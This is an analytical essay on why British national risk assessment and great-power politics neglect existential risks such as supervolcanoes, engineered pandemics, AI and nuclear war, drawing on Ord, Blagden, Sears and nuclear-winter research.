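The organisation responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the most severe version that planners still consider plausible. The 2019 methodology called for one scenario per risk, so that assessors would not compare the best case of one danger with the worst case of another. For volcanoes, the scenario is an eruption that sends ash into British airspace over three months, disrupting flights severely for up to 15 days and moderately for another 10.

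Officials then estimate the chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. For natural hazards and accidents, they use data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they consider the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They score this likelihood from 1 to 5.

They also score the harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. A formula combines these scores into one impact score. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the indicators used in the impact score.

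| Score | Likelihood in the assessment period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 guide uses the same likelihood bands. The impact scale also seems unchanged, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" score in the new register still means up to 200 deaths.

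The eruption scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which sets its position on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Under the 2019 methodology, officials used the matrix to help decide whether a risk needed its own plan or whether general preparations would be enough.

The register also describes a "variation" that is less likely than the main scenario but involves a much larger eruption, of at least 7 on the volcanic explosivity index, which runs from 0 to 8. Ash and gas would spread across the northern hemisphere, causing "widespread devastation", a humanitarian crisis and major disruption to supply chains. The equivalent entry in the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, contained the same variation. Neither edition scores it or places it on the matrix.

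The larger eruption has no score because officials chose flight disruption to represent all volcanic risk, not because it falls below a probability cut-off. Eruptions of that size happen roughly once or twice in a thousand years, most recently at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815. The chance of one in the next five years is between about 0.5% and 1%, hundreds of times higher than 1 in 100,000. The government says that planners consider many variations of each scenario, so they may still prepare for the larger eruption, but anyone who looks only at the matrix will think volcanoes are mainly a problem for airlines.

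### Ord's estimates on the British scale

The best-known estimates of existential risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six, and gave a separate figure for each main cause. These figures are his own judgements, informed by research, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. His figure for nuclear war is far below the chance that one will happen, because it covers only existential catastrophes and he thinks humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war.

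Comparing these figures with the British bands requires converting a chance per century into a chance over two or five years. The simplest assumption is that the risk stays constant. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe in a century, the chance of avoiding it for the whole century is 1 − *p*. With constant risk, the chance of avoiding it for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/100), so the chance of a catastrophe in that time is:

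1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/100)

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate per century | Chance in two years | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 0.21% | 0.53% |
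| All causes | 1 in 6 | 0.36% | 0.91% |

A cut-off of 1 in 100,000 over two years would exclude both the asteroid and the supervolcano. If officials had meant 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million, the cut-off would have excluded only the asteroid.

Nuclear war passes the test by a factor of two, but the methodology also states the threshold as 1 in 100,000 over a single year. Ord's estimate works out at almost exactly that figure, so his margin of error could put the risk on either side of it. In practice, officials could include a nuclear attack under the alternative test for malicious risks, since several states plainly have the capability. The classified assessment does include such an attack. A footnote to the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack on Britain or its interests overseas.

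Engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, the largest risks in the table, are well above the cut-off. Ord's total for all causes would score 2 for likelihood over either period, the same as drought in the 2025 register.

The assumption of constant risk is weakest for new technologies. Ord did not claim that the risk from artificial intelligence would be the same in every year of the century. If most of it fell within one decade, the five-year risk during that decade would be several times the figure in the table. Assessments that cover only the next two or five years would include such a risk only shortly before it peaked, which might be too late to prepare.

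Lengthening the period would bring some of these risks back into the assessment. Over the 20 years that officials used in 2010, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption is 1 in 50,000, enough to pass the later cut-off, and the total for all causes rises to 3.6%. But a longer period would make ordinary risks harder to tell apart, because many common emergencies would fall into the top likelihood band. A flood with a 10% chance in five years, for example, has a 34% chance in 20, assuming constant risk. A period of a few years also suits people who must decide how many pumps and generators to buy.

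### Why the larger risks still disappear

If a probability cut-off would not remove engineered pandemics, another part of the method must, and the choice of scenario matters most. The register already includes a pandemic, which the 2026 guide gives the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. A pandemic that threatened humanity's survival would be a less likely version of the same hazard, so officials could let the existing scenario represent it. They could treat it as an extreme variation without a score, as they did with the great eruption, or leave it out because its consequences resemble those of a more likely risk.

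The demand for evidence is a separate obstacle. In the 2019 assessment, officials mostly judged the likelihood of non-malicious risks from historical data and models, and of malicious risks from intelligence and expert judgement. An accident that has never happened has no historical record, and if nobody intends it, there are no plans for intelligence agencies to uncover. Ord's estimates are one philosopher's judgement, so they would not satisfy a department that wanted original data. Officials would have a fair reason to hesitate, because a number based on thin evidence can look as precise on a chart as one based on a century of flood records. However, a lack of evidence about a danger does not show that it is small, and a risk left under review has no position on the matrix, whatever its size.

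Simon Harwood, director of defence and security at Cranfield University, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) that the register contained "things that we are comfortable with" and that the government had no robust process for finding unknown dangers.

Among the risks that reach the matrix, any that would kill more than 1,000 people gets the highest score for deaths, which is 5. In 2019, officials thought an influenza pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of people in Britain, so this score already covered death tolls that differed by a factor of several hundred. Each step on the scale represents about five times as many deaths as the one before. If the scale continued at that rate, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11 and the death of everyone on Earth would score 14, instead of 5 for both.

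Five entries had the highest overall impact score in the 2025 register: a pandemic, a larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, a failure of the national electricity network, a nuclear accident in Britain, and a release of radiation from a nuclear site abroad. The 2026 edition raised the failure of water supplies to the same level. The country would recover from most of these events within years. An extinction event would get the same impact score, and its low likelihood would place it among the less urgent entries at that level.

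Multiplying likelihood by deaths gives about 1,400 expected deaths for a 1 in 50,000 chance of an event that kills all 69 million people in Britain. That is more than the number of actual deaths needed for the top score. The British method does not make this calculation, and there is reason to be wary of the result, because a small error in a tiny probability can change it greatly. But without some such comparison, the matrix cannot show when an unlikely event is bad enough to deserve more attention than a likely one.

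The scoring also focuses on harm in Britain, even when the event happens abroad. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes one state launching a nuclear strike because it wrongly believes another is about to attack. In 2025 this scenario had an impact score of 4, one point below a national power failure. That may be a reasonable estimate of the damage to Britain, but it leaves out the deaths abroad, which would be nearly all of them.

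### Blagden's criticisms

David Blagden, a lecturer in international security at the University of Exeter, has made the most sustained criticism of the method. His 2018 paper, *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment*, identifies nine problems with it, although he accepts that weighing severity against likelihood is a useful rule of thumb. In January 2021 the Lords committee asked him which problems mattered most, and he named three.

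Publication gives governments a political incentive to add risks or broaden the categories, because they do not want to face a disaster that the list left out. Blagden noted that the list had grown from 15 categories in 2010 to 20 in 2015 and 38 risks in 2020. The 2015 version included "instability overseas", which could mean almost anything. The 2026 register has 95 entries, eight of which are linked scenarios. He also argued that publication discourages governments from speaking plainly about powerful states. Britain was reluctant to describe Russia as a threat before the Ukraine crisis of 2014, and in 2015 it still presented China as a commercial partner.

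Single categories also contain events of very different sizes. "Terrorism" could mean the killing of the soldier Lee Rigby in London in 2013, which Blagden called tragic but statistically trivial, or a nuclear attack a hundred times worse than that of 11 September 2001. This problem bears most directly on existential risk, because grouping such events together hides the worst of them, much as the flight scenario hides the great eruption. The 2019 assessment acknowledged a related problem with narrow scenarios, using foot and mouth disease to show that one scenario can look unlikely while the combined chance of all similar outbreaks is much higher.

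Finally, Blagden criticised the separation of risks that can cause one another. An earlier assessment placed international military conflict in the top tier and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack in the second, even though such an attack is the worst possible outcome of a conflict. The 2019 methodology scored only single events, not several disasters at once. Officials have since partly addressed this criticism. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that policymakers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Security* (2026).

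Blagden wants the government to admit prominently that it cannot predict the future, keep the register public, and choose its priorities with more courage. He told the committee that a register that "covers the whole world" is uninformative. A government that took this advice might shorten the list and still leave extinction off it. His argument about variation within categories supports scoring the worst cases separately, though his emphasis on priorities is a reason not to add many new entries.

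### The officials' case for the method

The Cabinet Office's documents give a coherent reason for leaving some risks out. They present the assessment as a tool for preparing for emergencies and do not claim that it lists every danger. Many disasters have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, so planners can prepare for these without knowing the cause. They save detailed plans for the most serious risks. In 2019 the Cabinet Office called this approach "proportionate" and argued that it also gives some protection against unforeseen risks.

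The 2019 assessment warned against relying too heavily on the matrix, saying that a risk's position or colour should not by itself determine what the government does. It also acknowledged several weaknesses in the method, including less confidence in the estimates for malicious risks and difficulty comparing a sudden disaster with a continuing harm such as organised crime.

Planning for common consequences works well when an unexpected disaster resembles an expected one. Hospitals that can treat 1,000 casualties from a flood can treat many of the casualties from an explosion that nobody predicted. But the scale of these preparations depends on which scenarios officials include. The 2019 assessment gave an example with invented figures, in which a terrorist attack causes 400 casualties, an industrial accident 200, a riot 50 and a flood 1,000. Planners would prepare for 1,000 casualties, the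 highest of the four. Removing an extreme scenario from the list therefore also lowers the level of harm that general preparations are designed to handle.

Some extreme dangers also have consequences that ordinary emergencies do not. If ash darkened the sky and crops failed across the northern hemisphere, Britain could not make up for a poor harvest with imports, because its suppliers would be short of food too. Emergency generators and spare hospital beds would help little. Under the methodology, officials considered whether a proposed risk had unique consequences, which gave them a reason to include such a case. The great eruption could have qualified for that reason, but it remained a variation of the risk to aviation.

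The government has changed parts of the method in response to experience. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario in the public register assumed an illness like influenza. After Covid-19, officials began using several different scenarios for risks that a single scenario would represent too narrowly, and since 2025 they have updated the assessment continually. These reforms make it easier to include an unfamiliar disease but do not raise the ceiling on the impact scale or remove the rule against extremes.

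### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The 2022 assessment dropped what the government calls chronic risks, long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy, society or national security. Officials thought estimates of probability and impact worked poorly for these risks. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) was its first assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks. It covers 26 risks, including climate change, biodiversity loss, antibiotic resistance, the expansion of engineering biology and artificial intelligence. Ministers cited AI's inclusion when an MP asked about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the register, according to the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

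For the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, officials reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. They used no likelihood score or cut-off. The analysis also includes instructions for other organisations to run their own exercise. A group picks several chronic risks, writes short scenarios in which they combine, and keeps the most challenging one. It then works out the consequences two to three, three to five, and five to 20 years ahead, before deciding what to change now. Participants should not limit themselves "to what seems likely or acceptable".

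This fills part of the gap by letting officials consider dangers that may take decades to develop, and it does not exclude scenarios because they lack historical data. It also shows how slow changes contribute to sudden ones, as when antibiotic resistance makes a pandemic deadlier. In 2026 the government required the owners of every acute risk to show how chronic risks affect it.

The analysis is less suited to extinction risks. The same guidance warns workshops against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and says that the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad, as the present is. This is sensible advice for most planning, but it steers participants away from considering the worst outcomes. Without scores, officials also cannot easily compare a chronic risk with an acute one when dividing funding between them.

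Dividing risks between the two documents also makes it hard to place a sudden catastrophe that is unlikely this year but possible at any time in the next century. The register covers sudden events but leaves out extremes, while the Chronic Risks Analysis looks further ahead and concentrates on gradual harm. For example, the register includes an ordinary pandemic and the Chronic Risks Analysis includes engineering biology, but a group of officials would have to combine the two on their own initiative to consider an engineered pandemic, the event that most worries Ord.

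### Planning and budgets in the United States

American institutions also plan over short periods, though some studies look further ahead. Congress approves most defence funding one year at a time. The Pentagon's Future Years Defense Program sets out spending for the coming budget year and the four that follow. When federal emergency planners updated their national risk assessment in 2015, they estimated risks over the next three to five years. The annual intelligence assessment mainly covers the year ahead. In 2022, however, Congress asked for an assessment of catastrophic risks over 30 years.

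Some American planning looks decades ahead. *Global Trends 2040*, which the National Intelligence Council published in 2021, described how the world might change over about 20 years. The Navy regularly sends Congress a 30-year shipbuilding plan, because warships take years to build and then serve for decades. The shipbuilding plan affects spending far more than the trends study because it lists purchases, which shipyards, admirals and members of Congress have reasons to defend in each annual budget. NASA's asteroid search had no such list, but it had a measurable target, so legislators could see each year how many objects astronomers still had to find.

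## Why rivalry between great powers crowds out threats to humanity

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The American and Russian presidents repeated the statement in June 2021. Both governments had recognised the danger and given agencies the job of dealing with it, yet each still keeps thousands of warheads. Narrow mandates and short planning periods help explain why officials overlook a risk, but not why states leave in place a danger that their leaders describe in public. Several scholars of international relations explain this by the competition between states.

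### Destructive power and separate states

Sears argued in his 2021 article *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* that war and the balance of power no longer suit a world that can destroy itself. He based this view on a theory he called historical security materialism. The weapons and technologies of an age, its "forces of destruction", determine which "modes of protection" can keep people safe, and therefore which kinds of political unit make sense. City walls, for example, protected towns until cannon could knock them down, and larger states with standing armies took over the task. Sears saw a similar mismatch today, because people's survival has become interdependent while their protection is still national. A national army can stop an invasion, but it cannot keep out the soot from burning cities or a virus released on another continent.

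This argument strongly supports the claim that separate states cannot protect their citizens from everything, but it is a weaker guide to what will replace them. Cannon threatened rulers one at a time, so those who adapted could conquer or outlast those who did not, and others could copy them. A catastrophe that destroys every state leaves no survivor to copy. Many scholars also expect rivalry to continue whatever the dangers. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, a recent article in the journal *International Security*, calls great-power competition "endemic" to the modern system of states.

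### Two competing narratives

Sears examined why states do not adapt in his doctoral dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*). He used the concept of macrosecuritisation, which means securitisation above the level of the state, for example on behalf of all humanity. No world government can declare an emergency for everyone, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree.

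Sears thought two narratives compete for the leaders of each great power. In one, humanity needs protection from a shared danger. In the other, the nation needs protection from its rivals. A single technology can fit both. Under the first narrative the atomic bomb is the danger, and under the second the danger is the enemy's bomb and one's own is the defence. Macrosecuritisation fails when the national narrative wins and leaders fear their rivals more than the shared danger. Three variables influence which narrative prevails:

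- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- the power and interests of the domestic actors who define threats, such as scientists, officials and armed services;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

A numerical example in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) shows why the choice of narrative matters. Military leaders accept a 10% chance of human extinction because the alternative is a 99% chance of losing a war. If the gamble removed all risk of defeat, it would be worth taking whenever extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). Leaders who care only about the survival of their state will regard the two outcomes as about equally bad and take the gamble, while leaders who also count the rest of humanity will probably refuse, even if both groups agree on every probability.

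### International control of atomic energy, 1942–46

Sears's first case begins with the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the weapons before an arms race began. They refused, and agreed that someone should check that Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

After Hiroshima, international control of atomic energy had official support for a time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the bomb's spectacular effect and the sense of international crisis led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, head of a public power authority. They proposed that an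 international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They doubted that inspectors could police plants in national hands, because a government could divert material from a lawful reactor. If the authority alone could operate such plants, any national plant would be proof of a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before arranging controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes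 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports the view that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement the American advantage. Their suspicion had some basis, since the United States would have kept its bombs and expertise during the transition while foreigners surveyed Soviet uranium. Hobson and Corry worry that a powerful state might pass off its own interests as humanity's, which is fairly close to how Soviet leaders saw the plan.

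The national narrative won in both capitals, and each of Sears's variables helps to explain why. The distribution of power was unstable because everybody expected the American monopoly to end. Scientists who favoured international control had to compete with soldiers and members of Congress who wanted to keep the secret, especially after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. As for beliefs, Truman was "only half persuaded" and Stalin apparently never considered international control, according to *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, the author's online summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work.

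All three variables favoured the national narrative, so the case cannot show which of them mattered. If Stalin would have rejected any plan, the American debate between scientists and soldiers made no difference to the outcome.

Another explanation does not depend on narratives. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. A treaty needs inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating, but such inspections also reveal secrets that would help an enemy plan an attack. When no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, states do not sign, however much they fear the weapon. In 1946, the Soviet Union was secretive and faced the only country with atomic weapons. Foreign inspectors touring its mines and factories could have helped American bombers find their targets.

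### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968–72

Sears's second case ended in an agreement. A 1925 treaty had banned the use of biological weapons, but states could still make and store them. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, which many armed forces considered more useful. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He warned that they could cause global epidemics and harm future generations. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint chemical and biological treaty in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. In its preamble, the parties say they acted "for the sake of all mankind".

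The narrative of protecting humanity therefore prevailed, at least in the text. This was helped by the fact that the United States gave up little under the measure. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable on the battlefield, and the country could respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons. A ban might also stop poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing.

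The convention also avoided the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it had no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused might have a veto. Inspectors would have had a hard task anyway, because legality depends largely on purpose. Article 1, quoted in E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons*, prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, and the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

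The variables explain the signing reasonably well. By 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly matched the United States in nuclear weapons, which made the distribution of power more stable than in 1946. American scientists who opposed biological weapons, notably the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had access to the White House. Few American commanders fought to keep weapons they did not expect to use, and Nixon believed the country would lose nothing by giving them up.

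The variables are less good at explaining the secret Soviet programme that followed. Soviet scientists and officers had argued that the new biology had military potential, and some Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were cheating too. The variables can account for this if they are applied to each government separately. But that would mean the great powers agreed only on paper, and a theory that depends on consensus needs a way to distinguish real agreement from formal agreement before the cheating is discovered.

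### Whether three cases are enough

Sears's third case, artificial intelligence from 2014 onwards, was still unfolding when he wrote, so his theory rests mainly on two completed cases. Even if each of his three variables could take only two values, there would be eight possible combinations, more than three cases can cover. The two completed cases, a generation apart, also involved the same two superpowers.

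A historian can test the theory with only a few cases by using minutes and diaries to trace how a proposal failed and check whether leaders gave the reasons the theory predicts. The evidence about those reasons must be independent of the outcome, because a state's choice of national security does not by itself show that its leaders believed in the national narrative.

Cases of cooperation would be a better test. The United States and the Soviet Union both contributed to the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared complete in 1980, and both joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Neither problem threatened extinction, but the two rivals still cooperated on global dangers. These efforts also didn't require a state to give up a weapon it valued, as the Baruch Plan would have. Together with the biological convention, these cases suggest that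 the military sacrifice an agreement requires may matter as much as any of Sears's variables.

The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* provides more material for such comparisons by examining how China aligned itself with global security campaigns, including those on nuclear weapons and the climate. Sears died in March 2023, before he could turn his dissertation into a book.

### Nuclear deterrence

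Nuclear deterrence is the hard case because the security policy itself carries the existential risk. Planners try to prevent nuclear war by threatening to wage it. Considine (2025) writes in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* that survival has come to depend on a threat of total annihilation. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones treats deterrence as a form of securitisation that competes with securitisation on humanity's behalf.

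Deterrence theorists reply that nuclear deterrence has worked. The great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years to 1945 and have not fought one since. *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2023) sets out the main versions of this reply. Robert Jervis argued that mutually assured destruction makes victory impossible, which gives great powers a reason to keep the peace and avoid crises. Kenneth Waltz thought deterrence works automatically, even without arms control treaties. Others argue that a war between nuclear powers could stay conventional, just as Germany and its enemies did not use chemical weapons against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. Disarmament would also have dangers, because states would still know how to build the bomb and might race to rebuild it in a crisis.

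The long peace is evidence, but it cannot show that the risk is low enough. The table covers the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test and the next century, using the same constant-risk calculation as the comparison with Ord's estimates.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of avoiding it for 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
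| 2% | 21% | 87% |

Seventy-seven years of peace would be unsurprising if the annual risk were 0.1%, and about as likely as not if it were 1%. Uchaev and Kvartalnov cite a calculation by Joseph Nye in which the annual risk starts at 1% and keeps falling, so that the total for all time is only about 5%. They say the risk falls by 80% each year, but that would give a total of about 1.25%. A total of 5% requires a fall of 20% a year. They consider both a constant risk and a steady decline implausible, because the danger has risen and fallen with relations between the powers.

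Whether deterrence is worth the risk also depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill. Suppose deterrence prevents one war every 25 years as deadly as the Second World War, which killed about 70 million people. That saves 280 million lives a century. Uchaev and Kvartalnov cite an estimate that five billion people could die within two years of a full nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States. If so, expected deaths would exceed the lives saved if the risk of nuclear war were above 5.6% a century, or about 0.06% a year. If the war killed one billion people, the threshold would be 28% a century. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds if there were any chance that civilisation would not recover.

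Leaders have little reason to make this calculation. The 2026 lock-in article argues that the present generation in the nuclear states gets most of the benefit of fewer wars, while other countries and later generations bear most of the expected harm. Each new generation faces the same choice and can reasonably expect the disaster to come after its time. Surveys cited in the author's summary found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems, because it seems distant and beyond their control. By the time people widely recognised the danger, armed forces and alliances had formed around the bomb and made it hard to remove.

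Rivalry can also greatly increase the danger. Lewis-Jones describes a war game by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan. Three of its 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The designers set out to study how a war might escalate, so the figure is not a forecast, but it shows that players who understand deterrence can still persuade themselves to use nuclear weapons.

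### Nuclear winter in official planning

Whether a nuclear war would kill one billion people or five billion depends largely on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. If the theory is right, a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit in return could still starve, which scientists call "self-assured destruction". National and human survival would then largely coincide, so even a planner with no interest in the rest of humanity would have a reason to care about the smoke.

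American planning has taken little account of how nuclear war would affect the climate. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the Pentagon's assessments have covered only "prompt military effects" such as blast and local fallout. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a summary of a 2024 report by researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, similarly says that deterrence policy concentrates on the direct effects of a nuclear exchange and neglects a scientifically plausible risk of famine, including in countries that took no part.

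Congress asked for a new scientific review in its defence legislation for 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* on 25 June 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, paid for the study. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one detonation. It traced the effects from the explosions through fires, smoke and climate to harvests and society, but did no modelling of its own. Uncertainty accumulates at every step, and the committee concluded that existing knowledge does not allow precise estimates of the consequences of any given nuclear war.

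Ross reports broad agreement that a large quantity of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially. The main dispute is over how much soot would get there, which depends on what burns in a modern city, whether separate fires merge into a firestorm and how much soot the rain washes out. University scientists mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American warheads mostly doubt it. Ross attributes the division largely to institutional interests, since a finding of severe cooling would weaken the case for being able to strike first. He has a point about incentives, but they don't settle how high the smoke would rise, and he accepts that real uncertainties remain.

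Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that, at the launch, the panel recommended concentrating less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". The advice is partly about accuracy. Some older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than any country now has, or assumed that states would fire everything they owned, when the committee thought about half was more likely. The committee kept an exchange of 2,000 warheads among its scenarios, but researchers who study only the likelier wars may repeat the omission in Britain's risk register, where the worst version of a hazard gets no score.

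Congress has brought nuclear winter into official research, but this has not yet had much visible effect on how the armed forces plan. The National Academies recommended that American agencies coordinate projects to compare climate models, and a United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

### Identity and time as rival explanations

Sears explained failure mainly through fear of rivals. Lewis-Jones thinks states are also attached to nuclear weapons because the weapons support their identity. He draws on the idea of "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, as distinct from its physical safety. States meet this need through routines, which can include a hostile relationship. During the Cold War, opposing the Soviet Union became part of how the United States understood itself. NATO declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance as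 long as nuclear weapons exist. Disarmament would threaten such an identity even if it made the state safer.

Lewis-Jones reasons that survival cannot be the logic behind deterrence, because deterrence puts survival at risk. This does not follow, since a government may consider deterrence dangerous and still think disarming in front of an armed rival would be worse. His account is more persuasive where the military need is less clear, as with Britain, which has kept its own arsenal while relying on American protection through NATO. It is less persuasive for South Africa, which dismantled its small arsenal around 1990. The country's identity was changing as apartheid ended, but the military threats on its borders were receding at the same time, so either change could explain the decision.

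Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that the modern state depends on the assumption that history has no end. Medieval empires could claim authority by preparing for the last days, but the kings who built modern states in France and England banned apocalyptic prophecy. If time is open-ended, it seems natural for separate states to compete indefinitely. Nuclear weapons could end human history, and people who take this possibility seriously tend to question national sovereignty, as Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell did in their 1955 manifesto.

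States escape the contradiction by what Uchaev and Kvartalnov call "eternalising" nuclear weapons, or treating them as compatible with an endless future. Some strategists deny that a nuclear war would be catastrophic. Others expect technology to remove the danger, as Reagan did with his plan for a missile shield, and the Golden Dome in the current American strategy fits this description too. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) applies the argument to the atomic debates of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992, and finds that policymakers were inclined to interpret both dangers in this way.

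The theory has the advantage of covering climate change, which need not involve an enemy. But it is hard to refute, because anyone who demands limits on sovereignty is taken to have understood that time is finite, and anyone who doesn't is taken to have eternalised the threat. Reagan did not fit neatly into either group. He wanted a technological shield, but he also discussed abolishing nuclear weapons with Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, without proposing to give up any sovereignty.

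The end of the Cold War offers a way to compare these explanations. As rivalry eased, the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000 today, which supports Sears. But even in the 1990s, when relations between Washington and Moscow were at their best, neither government seriously prepared to give up its last weapons. Fear of a rival can explain much of the rise and fall in numbers, but it explains less well why thousands of warheads remained when there was little to fear. Habit, identity and the difficulty of verifying abolition probably all played a part in that.

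## Why existential risk research grew up apart from defence policy

Scholars of war and bureaucracy have spent decades studying why states keep dangerous weapons. Existential risk research became an academic subject in the early 2000s through the work of people who made little use of that scholarship, mostly philosophers and a few scientists. The gap between their field and defence policy therefore comes partly from the research side, including the questions they chose and the donors who funded them.

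### Thinkers of the nuclear age

Early writing about the end of humanity was usually also about states and their weapons. "Gentlemen: You Are Mad!", an essay the American critic Lewis Mumford published in March 1946, accused the officials in charge of the atomic bomb of governing like madmen "in the name of order and security". The philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of human extinction in a BBC broadcast in December 1954, issued his manifesto with Einstein the next year, and later led protests against British nuclear weapons. Günther Anders, a German philosopher, argued in 1956 that people could not imagine the effects of what they could now build, and so could not fear the bomb as much as they should.

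John Herz brought the subject into the study of international relations. In 1950 he named the "security dilemma", in which a state arms for its own safety, frightens its neighbours into arming too, and ends up no safer. His 1959 book *International Politics in the Atomic Age* argued that nuclear weapons had broken the "hard shell" of the territorial state, meaning its ability to protect the people within its borders. Sears made a similar argument about sixty years later.

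Defence institutions had their own researchers studying catastrophe. At RAND, a research organisation that began as a US Air Force project, Herman Kahn estimated how many Americans would survive a nuclear war and how long the economy would take to recover. Kahn disagreed with Russell about almost everything, but both were concerned with nuclear weapons.

Existential risk research and defence policy have different origins. Bostrom, who gave the field of existential risk its founding definition in 2002, came to the subject through transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans. *Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) divides the field's history into three waves. An openly transhumanist outlook shaped the first, and the second grew out of longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to the distant future.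 Researchers did not engage closely with neighbouring fields such as disaster studies until the third.

### Oxford and Cambridge

In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of the gift funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for three years. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom wanted clever people who could work on subjects with no settled method. One of his earliest recruits, Anders Sandberg, belonged to the same online transhumanist community as Bostrom.

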